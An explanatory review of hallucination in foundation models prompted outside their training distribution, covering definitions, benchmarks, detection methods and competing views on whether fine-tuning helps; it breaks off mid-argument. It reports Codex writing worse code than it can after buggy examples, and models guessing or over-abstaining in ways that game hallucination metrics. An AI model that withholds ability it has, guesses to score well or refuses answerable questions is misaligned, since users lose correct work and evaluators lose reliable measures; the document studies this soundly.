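# Hallucination in Foundation Models Prompted Outside Their Training Distribution, and Whether Fine-Tuning Fixes It

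## Foundation models, prompting and fine-tuning

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained on very broad data so that people can adapt or prompt it to do many tasks. Familiar examples include the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini; others handle images, audio or robot control. Most of what people ask of these models is well within what the training data covered. When a request concerns a task or fact that the data barely covered or omitted, the model may give a wrong answer that is as fluent as any other. Many authors call this a hallucination. Definitions differ, but the term roughly means a plausible output that is false, is unsupported or violates the task's constraints. An obvious remedy is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning reduces hallucination, and some have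 found that it can increase it.

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose "foundation" because such a model is an unfinished base on which others build, and they warned that whatever is built on it inherits its defects.

### Pre-training and prompts

Pre-training is the first and longest stage. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given a stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary to come next. The training procedure checks this against the token that really did come next, and nudges the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) so that this token becomes slightly more probable. Then it moves on and does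 the same again, across a large part of the public internet. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies its own right answers. The probability of a whole passage $x$ of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

A model that predicts tokens well has approximated its training distribution, which is the range and relative frequency of the inputs, tasks and facts in its training data.

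Training a model to predict text produces something more useful than autocomplete because good prediction requires many skills. Wei's *Some intuitions about large language models* gives examples. To continue "The capital of Denmark is" a model needs geography, for "The word for 'pretty' in Spanish is" it needs some Spanish, and for "3 + 8 + 4 =" it needs arithmetic. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) found such material in the 40 gigabytes of web text on which they trained GPT-2, including news stories that quote a politician in French and then give the English, which amounts to a translation exercise. They describe a system for one task as estimating $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$, whereas a general system has to estimate $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$, where the task can also be given as text. GPT-2 had no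 training on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, yet it matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had learned from more than 127,000 examples.

A prompt is the text that specifies the task. Researchers call a prompt zero-shot if it contains only an instruction ("translate to French") and few-shot if it adds worked examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) compared the two on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, usually with between 10 and 100 examples in the few-shot prompts. On the trivia test TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. Doing a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning, although the model's weights don't change. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a way of activating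 what the model learned in pre-training. Brown and colleagues left open whether the examples teach GPT-3 a task or only help it recognise one, and researchers still argue about it.

### Three ways of being outside the training distribution

An input, task or fact is out of distribution (OOD) if it is absent from the training data or appears there only very rarely. The term covers three situations that share little except the risk of a wrong answer.

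One way a prompt can fall outside the training distribution is by pairing a familiar task with an unfamiliar input. For example, a user might ask for a summary, a task with many examples in web text, but paste in the transcript of a phone call between two fishermen who speak in a thick dialect and leave half their sentences unfinished.

In an untrained task, by contrast, the training data did not represent the rule that turns inputs into answers. Suppose a family invents a card game and asks a chatbot to score a hand. The request uses only ordinary words, and the training data describe many card games, but none with this scoring. If the chatbot scored the hand by the rules of rummy, its answer would look sensible to anyone who didn't know the family's rules.

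Unknown facts are those that a model never produces correctly, however one phrases the question. Birthdays are the usual example. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. More reasoning would not have helped, since a birthday cannot be inferred from other facts about a person. The definition depends on the model's behaviour, so a fact can be in the training data and still be unknown to the model, particularly if it appears only once. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the data, a model that has only been pre-trained will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

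These categories have no sharp boundaries. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest demonstration, testing GPT-4 on pairs of tasks that are equally hard in principle, but where one is more common online. One pair used a cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 13 are over a hundred times more common in internet text than shifts of 12, because 13 is a long-standing convention for hiding spoilers and punchlines. GPT-4 correctly decoded one sentence from a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." It decoded the same sentence from a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 also gave the right result when multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

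A model's accuracy depends on how rare the answer is as well as how rare the task is. When McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was an unlikely one. OpenAI's o1, which was trained for step-by-step reasoning, did better overall but showed the same pattern. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% to 92%, depending on how probable the decoded text was. Both models are long out of date, and their scores are no guide to how current models perform. But the experiments show that accuracy fell gradually as rarity increased, with no sudden drop where the training data ran out.

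Outsiders can seldom check where a given request falls. Developers rarely publish their training data, and the collections are so large and mixed that, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) puts it, the boundary between inside and outside has become blurry. Even Brown and colleagues, who had assembled GPT-3's data themselves, described their novel tasks only as unlikely to be in it. A common substitute is to let the model's own predictions stand in for the missing data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity, which for a text of $N$ tokens is

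$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The study checked the substitute on OLMo, a family of models whose training data are public, and found that perplexity tracked how often a statement's word sequences occurred in the data. This result is decent support for using perplexity on closed models, though it remains a substitute.

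### Kinds of fine-tuning

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the change affects everyone who later uses that copy. Fine-tuning methods differ in the signal they train on.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with target answers. The procedure is that of pre-training, except that it usually scores only the tokens of the answer. For a prompt $x$ and target $y$, it minimises

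$$-\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The oldest form of fine-tuning uses input-output pairs from a single task, such as sorting complaints by department. Brown and colleagues say it typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. They also note that each task needs a new dataset, and that a model may learn accidental features of a narrow dataset and then do badly on anything slightly different.

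Instruction tuning is SFT on a wide mixture of tasks, each phrased as a request. Its purpose is to get the model to follow instructions, including ones not in the mixture, more than to teach it any particular task.

Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between answers rather than on a single target answer. People, or another model, choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on these pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one while keeping the model close to its starting point.

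In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained to imitate human comparisons of answers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) credits RLHF with making chatbots respond well to blunt questions without carefully designed prompts. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer instead. Someone also has to decide what reward "I don't know" receives. If it and a wrong answer both receive zero, guessing is the better policy because a guess is sometimes right.

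Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) often appears in the same list, but it is a way to limit how many numbers training can change. Much of a language model consists of large weight matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Many researchers use LoRA for SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning because it requires fewer computing resources.

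Commercial chatbots have usually been through several of these stages before release. An experiment on a base model, which has only been pre-trained, therefore tests something different from an experiment on a finished chatbot. Any further training can also cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities or facts the model learned earlier. *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell, 2025) lists this among the unforeseen effects of patching a model for new situations.

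### Accuracy, hallucination rate and abstention rate

A typical factual test sorts responses into three categories. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, which describes a set of short factual questions, labels them correct, incorrect and not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and the abstention rate is the share not attempted. Most such tests count every incorrect answer as a hallucination, but they differ in what they divide that count by to get the hallucination rate.

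Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 40 of them correctly. After fine-tuning, it declines 40 of the 60 questions it used to get wrong. A cruder fine-tuning might instead make it decline nine in ten questions at random.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong ÷ all questions | Wrong ÷ questions answered | Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
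| Selective tuning | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20% | 33% | 33% |
| Random refusal | 4 | 6 | 90 | 6% | 60% | 6% |

Neither kind of tuning taught the model any new facts. Selective tuning was still useful because it cut wrong answers by two thirds and kept the right ones. Random refusal only made the model useless, yet it has the best score in two of the three columns. Dividing wrong answers by questions answered reveals this failure, but a model could score a perfect 0% on that measure by answering one easy question and declining 99. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), which defines hallucination rate as wrong answers over all questions, therefore says that accuracy among answered questions must be read together with coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

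Real models show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web article that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. Wrong answers therefore fell from 75% to 26% of all questions, but from 76% to 54% of the questions answered. If anything, the newer model recalled slightly less. In a clearer example from *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B matched the reference descriptions equally often, 38.80% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% of questions and Gemma on 58.67%, a difference due entirely to abstention.

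The testing company Artificial Analysis divides by questions not answered correctly. In Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), *AA-Omniscience*, its benchmark of 6,000 specialist questions, the rate is

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{partially correct} + \text{incorrect} + \text{abstained}}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. It is useful, but easy to misread as the chance that a given answer is false. Out of 100 questions, a model with 79 right answers and 10 wrong ones scores 48%, while one with 20 right and 10 wrong scores 12.5%. In the original results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. The much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. In the revised version of October 2026, Artificial Analysis'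 *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, but two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by the tiny LFM3-1.7B at 8%.

Other tests use a restricted set of questions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a hallucination whenever a model answers when it should have abstained. One of its tests consists of 100 items on which abstaining is always correct, so a model that refused everything would get full marks. The abstention rate is also ambiguous, because it combines refusals that prevented a wrong answer with refusals that withheld a correct one. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) therefore warns against treating a higher rate as better. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.40% of the questions in *KGHaluBench*, but that figure alone does not show how many of them it would have answered correctly.

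## When a wrong answer counts as a hallucination

### Fluent but unrelated translations

Machine translation researchers linked hallucination to unfamiliar inputs some years before ChatGPT. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English system on 1.1 million sentence pairs from medical documents, then tested it on software documentation, law, the Koran and film subtitles. For a German line meaning "But be subtle about it", the system produced the fluent but unrelated sentence "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment".

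To find out how common this was, the lead author judged 100 random sentences from each domain without knowing which system had produced them. He rated adequacy by comparing the translation with the German, and fluency by reading the English alone. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent. The system hallucinated on 2% of medical sentences and 35% of sentences from the other domains. He also judged 2% of the human translations mixed in as a control to be hallucinations, so the medical figure may be just noise in the judging.

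An older statistical system hallucinated on only 4% of the unfamiliar sentences, although 57% of its translations there were inadequate. Its inadequate translations usually read badly, so they didn't count as hallucinations. Müller and colleagues attribute the difference to a mechanism in statistical systems that makes the output cover the whole source sentence. Neural systems have no such mechanism. A neural translator is a language model of English conditioned on a numerical representation of the German. If that representation is unlike anything from training, the model can in effect generate probable English without using it, which for the neural system here meant medical English.

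The other domains may have been harder to translate. To check this, the researchers trained another system on all five domains and scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The score on law rose from 25.3 to 62.3, about level with medical text, so the missing training data explains most of that gap. But the Koran reached only 15.9 and subtitles 18.5, so those two domains were hard even for a system trained on them.

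Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, used the same data with new judges and found nearly the same rates, 1–2% on medical text and 33–35% elsewhere. They attributed part of the problem to exposure bias. In training, the model predicts each word from the correct preceding words, but in use it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. They compared the probabilities the model gave to correct translations with those it gave to random medical sentences of the same length. The correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few words. After that the two were about equally probable, so a translation that started badly received little further penalty.

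Wang and Sennrich then fine-tuned the model with minimum risk training, which scores whole translations the model generates. Hallucinations on the unfamiliar domains fell to 26–29%, without any training text from those domains. This is an early case of fine-tuning reducing hallucination outside the tuned domain, though the effect was modest and partly due to worse English. The untuned model had translated a Koranic line about not listening to deniers as "Do not drive or use machines". The tuned model produced "Do not apply to dleugner", which contains a mangled piece of the German word for denier. The judges found this neither adequate nor fluent, so it no longer counted as a hallucination. Wang and Sennrich still preferred it because it at least reflected the source.

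Later translation research, such as *Progressive Translation* (2023), still defined a hallucination as fluent or partly fluent output unrelated to the source. The weak point of this definition is the judgement of fluency, on which Wang and Sennrich's annotators agreed in only 66% of cases, compared with 82% for adequacy.

### A definition for any task

The translation definition needs a source text to compare the output with. A chatbot that answers from memory has no such text, and a robot's output may be a movement. Chakraborty and colleagues, who surveyed the use of foundation models in robots and self-driving cars, found the existing definitions too disparate to cover such cases and wrote a general one. It has four parts:

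- Compliance means that the output meets hard constraints, which it must never break.
- Desirability means that the output tries to meet soft constraints, which a cost or reward function measures.
- Relevancy means that the content stays within a set of topics.
- Plausibility means that the phrasing resembles normal output for the task, according to some critic.

A hallucination is an output that is plausible but fails on at least one of the other three counts. Writing $C$, $D$, $R$ and $P$ for the four properties, the condition is

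$$P \land (\lnot C \lor \lnot D \lor \lnot R)$$

Developers decide what each property means for their own application, and they can leave some out.

For question answering, the survey suggests agreement with a database of facts as the hard constraint, an informative tone as the soft constraint, and no references to unrelated topics. DeepSeek-V3 gave Adam Kalai's birthday as 3 July, which is a hallucination under these constraints because it looks like a normal answer but contradicts the facts. A developer without a database can define compliance as consistency between several answers to the same question. This check would also have caught DeepSeek-V3's error, since the model gave three different dates, but it would miss a wrong date that a model gave every time.

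In the survey's driving example, a car uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to find a petrol station. The model lists a station that has closed, plans a route against the flow of traffic and reports pedestrians who aren't there. The station listing and the pedestrian report are false statements. The definition also covers the route, even though it isn't a statement, because it breaks a hard constraint while looking like an ordinary route. For the same reason, it covers a robot that tries to pick something up with its gripper already full, and a program that calls a software package that doesn't exist.

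The survey doesn't always require a hallucination to be plausible. For control tasks, its only criteria are that the action must be possible and should complete the plan efficiently. Without a plausibility condition, every impossible or wasteful movement counts as a hallucination, so the term no longer distinguishes hallucinations from other errors.

Kalai and colleagues use a much shorter definition, in which a hallucination is a plausible falsehood. They divide plausible outputs into valid ones and errors, and treat hallucinations as a special case of error. A misspelled greeting, for example, is an error but not a hallucination. This definition is closer to how most people use the word, and it doesn't depend on what a developer wants. But it doesn't clearly apply to the wrong-way route, because a route is neither true nor false.

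Many authors also separate intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the input, as when an article puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the summary puts it in Rome. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the input doesn't support and nobody can verify, such as the claim that Paris has Europe's largest rainforest. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" a little differently, for output that contradicts the training data or the outside world.

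Some studies of fine-tuning use a far narrower measure, counting only errors on questions that the model answered correctly before tuning:

$$\frac{\text{correct before tuning and wrong after}}{\text{correct before tuning}}$$

This restriction is meant to rule out ignorance. If the model answered a question correctly before tuning and incorrectly afterward, either the tuning did some damage or the earlier answer was a lucky guess. But the measure can get worse while overall accuracy improves. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and never abstains. Tuning makes it lose 4 of those correct answers and gain 10 new ones. Its wrong answers fall from 60 to 54, so it produces fewer plausible falsehoods. Yet its hallucination rate by the narrow measure rises from zero to 10%, because it now gets 4 of the original 40 wrong.

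### Hard cases

Suppose a model with no information about someone's birthday guesses the date correctly. The answer is true, so it isn't a plausible falsehood, and it agrees with the database, so it satisfies Chakraborty and colleagues' constraint. But Kalai and colleagues note another common definition, under which a hallucination is any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. The lucky guess is a hallucination by that definition, and I think most people would agree that something has gone wrong.

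Guesses at a person's birthday are rarely right, so counting wrong answers gives nearly the same total as counting answers that had no basis. On yes/no questions, the two counts can differ widely. A model that knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest at random will score 65% on average. Only 35% of its answers will be wrong, although 70% had no basis.

Definitions also differ on whether garbled output counts. Translation researchers, and anyone else who requires plausibility, don't count "Do not apply to dleugner" as a hallucination. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) would include it, because it defines a hallucination as output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the prompt. The paper also describes a summariser trained on BBC articles that often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". This response is fluent and irrelevant, so it meets both the translation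 definition and the one in *AP-OOD*. But it may well be true, in which case it isn't a plausible falsehood, and few readers would mistake it for a summary.

"Plausible" can mean well formed or believable. Chakraborty and colleagues' formal definition is about syntax, but their discussion of it is about whether an output could deceive the user. Syntax is easier to measure, but the harm an output does depends more on whether the user finds it believable.

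The third hard case is a model that can do a task but doesn't. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes this in Codex, an OpenAI model fine-tuned on public code. The researchers gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. When the examples contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it did after correct examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Instructing Codex to write correct code regardless of earlier bugs helped only a little.

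The paper calls this an alignment failure rather than incompetence. A model fails in this way if it produces one output when the user would prefer another, even though it can produce the preferred output and can tell which one the user wants. This happens because Codex learned to continue code the way its training data would, and buggy code is usually followed by more bugs. The buggy prompts might also have made the model's output worse by being out of distribution, but the researchers thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, since public code is full of such mistakes.

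Chakraborty and colleagues describe the effects of alignment failure as similar to those of hallucination, and their definition of hallucination includes buggy code that looks fine. The distinction still matters for fine-tuning, because a model that already has an ability may need only a little training to use it reliably, whereas one that lacks the ability has to learn it. One of the Codex paper's tests of whether a model is capable of a behaviour is whether fine-tuning on a relatively small amount of data produces it, provided that the tuning draws out a latent ability rather than adding a new one. But success after fine-tuning can't by itself show which happened.

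### Out-of-distribution errors and hallucinations

The translation experiments make it tempting to treat hallucination as another name for OOD error. A better way to relate them is through what Gumaan calls hallucination risk. Let $H(M,x)$ be 1 if model $M$ hallucinates on input $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. The risk is the average over a distribution $\mathcal{X}$ of inputs:

$$R_{\text{hall}}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X}}[H(M,x)]$$

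The risk of hallucination depends on the inputs as much as on the model. Müller and colleagues found hallucination rates of 2% on medical text and 35% elsewhere. A translator with those rates has an overall risk of 5.3% if a tenth of its users' sentences come from unfamiliar domains, and 18.5% if half do. A low rate on a test set is therefore good evidence about new prompts only if they resemble the test prompts.

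Hallucinations can also occur on familiar inputs. If many web pages repeat a misconception, a model may learn it and repeat it when asked. Kalai and colleagues list such errors in the training data as one source of hallucination and OOD prompts as another. They also show that the sources can be hard to tell apart. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and the question may well have been unusual. But DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, counted letters reliably, so Kalai and colleagues think a poor model was probably a bigger factor than an unfamiliar prompt.

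*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about vision-language models: OOD data can trigger hallucinations, but not every hallucination comes from a change in distribution. The benchmark contains about 40,000 yes/no questions on whether a photograph contains a particular kind of object. The objects are common, but they appear in an unusual form or have little to do with the main subject of the scene. The hard set consists of objects that two image-text matching models, CLIP and BLIP-2, both flagged as poorly matched to the picture. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92% on ordinary image-object pairs to 65% on the hard set, and Gemini's fell from 91% to 64%. These models are now old, so the drop may be a different size for current ones.

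The results also illustrate that an OOD input need not produce a hallucination. Even if GPT-4o guessed with a 50% chance of being right whenever it failed to recognise an object, its score of 65% implies that it recognised about 30% of the objects. Many of the errors were omissions, in which a model answered that an object in the image was absent. Such an answer is a plausible falsehood, but the general definition's rule for image captions requires only that every object described appear in the image, so a caption that left the object out would not break it.

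This benchmark is somewhat circular. Lin and colleagues selected images that two models matched poorly, then reported that other models also performed poorly on them. They partly address this by comparing their data with the training data of open models, and they found very little overlap. For closed models such as GPT-4o, they had to infer that the images were out-of-distribution from the drop in accuracy itself.

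Even if OOD inputs and hallucinations are different things, methods for detecting OOD inputs might help find hallucinations. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, using two detectors that coauthors Liu and Qin had developed earlier for ordinary classifiers.

The idea is to treat each step of text generation as a classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a class. At each step the model computes a vector $z$, and its last layer scores each token $c$ with a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$. If $\hat{c}$ is the top-scoring token, one detector estimates how far $z$ would have to move before $c$ overtook it:

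$$\frac{|(w_{\hat{c}} - w_c)^\top z + (b_{\hat{c}} - b_c)|}{\lVert w_{\hat{c}} - w_c \rVert}$$

A short distance means the model was close to producing something else. The detector rescales these distances, averages them over the rival tokens and then over the whole answer, and flags the answer if the average is low.

Liu and colleagues tested this on commonsense and mathematics questions, counting any incorrect response as a hallucination. They report AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one (50% is chance). The detector scored 69–76% on Llama-3.2-3B and 72–78% on Qwen-2.5-7B when the number of rival tokens was tuned for each dataset. Perplexity, a simpler measure of uncertainty, scored 63–73% and 62–72%. The detector needs only one answer and adds about 2% to the time per token. Its advantage can shrink when answers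 are only a few tokens long, as in TriviaQA and often in questions about unknown facts.

This is a useful improvement, but it isn't evidence that hallucinations are OOD errors. The original detectors use the average of $z$ over the training data, which is impractical to compute for a large language model. Liu and colleagues replaced it with a value derived from the last layer's weights, which is zero for Llama. In a test of their other detector, this substitute worked better than an average estimated from the task's training questions. The detectors pick up the model's uncertainty about its next token, and a model can be uncertain about a familiar question or confident about an unfamiliar one.

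Hofmann and colleagues instead studied how to detect unfamiliar inputs. They call an input OOD if its probability density under the training distribution is below a threshold, $p_{\text{ID}}(x) < \epsilon$. Using a summariser trained on BBC articles, their detector separated those articles from other news, Reddit posts and chat dialogues with an average AUROC of 98.9%. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison with Liu and colleagues' results, and a foundation model's training data has no such clear boundary. This kind of detector also doesn't check whether the output is wrong. Refusing every image in OODBench's hard set would prevent all of GPT-4o's mistakes there, but it would also prevent all of its correct answers.

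### What the broad definition gains and blurs

Chakraborty and colleagues' definition lets researchers discuss a chatbot's false date and a car's illegal route in the same terms. It also requires developers to write down, before testing, what their system must do and what it should preferably do. The definition is especially useful for tasks the system wasn't trained on. If a chatbot scores a family's invented card game by the rules of rummy, for example, the error is easier to describe as a broken constraint than as a false claim about the world.

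The drawback is that very different failures get the same name. If a developer asks for an informative tone, a true but sarcastic answer can count as a hallucination. Two companies with different requirements could report different hallucination rates for identical outputs. The label also doesn't identify the cause, which might be a missing fact, an ability the prompt failed to bring out, or a misconception learned from the web. There is no reason to expect the same training to fix all of these.

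The definition of hallucination can determine in advance whether fine-tuning appears to work. Under the broad definition, any plausible output that departs from desired behaviour is a hallucination, so tuning that makes a model behave as its developer wants will reduce hallucination almost automatically. Under the narrow measure, the rate before tuning is zero by construction, so tuning can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

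## Three views of the cause and of what fine-tuning can do

People who agree on what counts as a hallucination can still disagree about its cause, and therefore about whether fine-tuning will help. The simplest explanation is a gap in the training data. Another is that supervised fine-tuning itself teaches models to attempt questions they can't answer. A third is that hallucinations originate in the statistics of pre-training and persist because tests reward guessing.

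### Missing coverage

Software companies often tell customers that a model hallucinates because it wasn't trained for their field. Red Hat's *When LLMs day dream*, a guide for businesses, calls the lack of domain-specific training data the "primary source" of hallucinations. On this view, general-purpose models learn mostly from general web text, so they lack specialist knowledge and can't handle new technical terms. A model has to predict a next token whatever the question, so it produces probable phrases when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Training on relevant and accurate material would supply the missing knowledge, so the model would no longer make things up.

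Red Hat therefore lists fine-tuning first among its remedies and promotes InstructLab, its open-source project with IBM, as a way to do it. Red Hat has an interest in this conclusion and offers no measurements showing that missing data is the main cause. But it also recommends retrieval, searching a collection of documents and adding relevant passages to the prompt, and concedes that nobody can yet eliminate hallucinations completely.

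The translation experiments of Müller and colleagues are better evidence for this view, since adding the missing domains to the training data closed most of the gap on law. The view is also plausible for any task with a general rule. For example, a chatbot fine-tuned on a few hundred scored hands of a family's card game might learn the scoring and apply it to new hands.

Facts are a harder case, because learning one person's birthday doesn't help with anyone else's. To prevent hallucinations about birthdays this way, developers would have to train the model on every birthday anyone might ask about. The view also doesn't explain why a model gives a wrong answer when a gap in its training data leaves it without the right one. "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens too, so having to predict the next token doesn't force a model to invent a date.

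### Learned guessing

Fine-tuning may have taught the model to invent a date. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a talk at Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), that supervised learning is not enough to avoid hallucination. According to the news site The Decoder, he argued that a pre-trained model contains a kind of knowledge graph, or network of linked facts, and that fine-tuning teaches it a function that turns those facts into answers.

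Suppose a fine-tuning example pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "sci-fi". If the model learned this fact in pre-training, the example trains it to answer from stored facts. Now suppose another example pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "*Solo*", and the pre-training data never mentioned that film. The answer is correct, but the model has no stored fact to draw on, so the example trains it to answer even when it lacks the information.

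Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a note inspired by the talk, set out the argument in more detail. He applies it only to knowledge-seeking questions, which a model has to answer from what it learned in training. Summaries and translations are different because the source is in the prompt, and so are stories, which are supposed to be invented. For knowledge-seeking questions, the argument runs roughly as follows:

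1. SFT trains a model to reproduce the target answer, whether or not the model knows it.
2. The people who write the target answers can't tell which facts the model has learned, so they can't leave out the unknown ones.
3. If the model knows an answer, SFT teaches it to use its knowledge.
4. If the model doesn't know an answer, it may memorise that one answer, which is harmless but of little use. Or it may learn to produce answers without knowledge.
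5. SFT is supposed to teach behaviour that generalises to new questions. If it succeeds on the unknown answers, it teaches the model to make things up.

Goldberg's summary is that "supervised training teaches the model to lie", although every target answer may be true.

The mathematics of SFT lends this some support, because unknown answers produce the strongest updates. For a one-token answer to which the model gives probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and its derivative with respect to the token's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is $p - 1$. If the model gives a known answer a probability of 0.95, training pushes the score up with a strength of 0.05. If the model is choosing evenly among 365 dates, the strength is 0.997, about 20 times as much.

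But Goldberg goes too far in writing that the argument "provably holds". Whether a model memorises an unknown answer or learns a habit of making up answers is an empirical question, and his note contains no experiments. Other researchers have since run controlled tests.

If the argument is right, training one model on another's answers should cause the same problem. In early 2023, many developers were fine-tuning small public models on ChatGPT's output, a method popularised by Alpaca. Schulman predicted that the small models would hallucinate more, because ChatGPT's answers contained facts they didn't have. Goldberg pointed out that a small model might also learn to decline questions it could have answered, because ChatGPT had declined them.

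Both recommend reinforcement learning because it scores answers that the model itself produces. Invented answers are usually wrong and tend to score badly, so the model learns to rely on what it knows or abstain. According to The Decoder, Schulman thinks SFT can supply examples of expressing doubt, challenging a premise or admitting an error, while reinforcement learning teaches the model when to do these things. This requires the model to have some idea of what it knows, which Schulman said models do seem to have for simple questions.

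Goldberg adds that reinforcement learning alone may fail, since a model that never says "I don't know" is never rewarded for it. He suggests starting with some supervised examples, then giving a very high reward for correct answers, a medium to low reward for abstaining and a strongly negative reward for wrong answers. He warns that this is hard to get right and that a model might learn to abstain too often.

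OpenAI's rewards at the time were cruder. They came from human comparisons, which give little indication of how much worse a false answer is. The raters sometimes lacked the information to check a claim, and Schulman worried that they were approving whatever sounded convincing.

One of several objections in the comments under Goldberg's note cited OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, which Schulman co-wrote. In one of its figures, SFT models hallucinated less than both base models and models trained further with RLHF. Another reader replied that the figure combined several sizes of model. SFT beat RLHF on hallucination only at the largest size, and by less than RLHF's lead on measures such as following explicit constraints. This reply doesn't explain why SFT models hallucinated less than base models. A better reply is that the figure reported made-up content in tasks such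 as summarisation, where the source is in the prompt, and Goldberg's argument doesn't cover such tasks.

Other readers questioned whether fine-tuning leaves a model's knowledge unchanged. If training adjusts all the weights, it might add *Solo* to the model's facts, much as pre-training would. One reader brought up arithmetic, which is neither a stored fact nor a text in the prompt. By this reader's account, OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model that could add two 40-digit numbers but made errors if one of them had 25 digits, and fine-tuning for the education charity Khan Academy corrected its arithmetic. If so, fine-tuning can complete a skill that pre-training left half-learned, as the missing-coverage view predicts.

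There is also a gap in the case for reinforcement learning, which discourages invention only if a wrong answer scores worse than an abstention.

### Errors from error-free data

Kalai and colleagues start earlier, with pre-training. They set out to show that a model would make errors even if its training data contained none. This needs proof because a model can avoid errors entirely by always outputting "I don't know" or by reciting random passages from error-free data. But neither kind of model represents the distribution of language well, which is the aim of pre-training.

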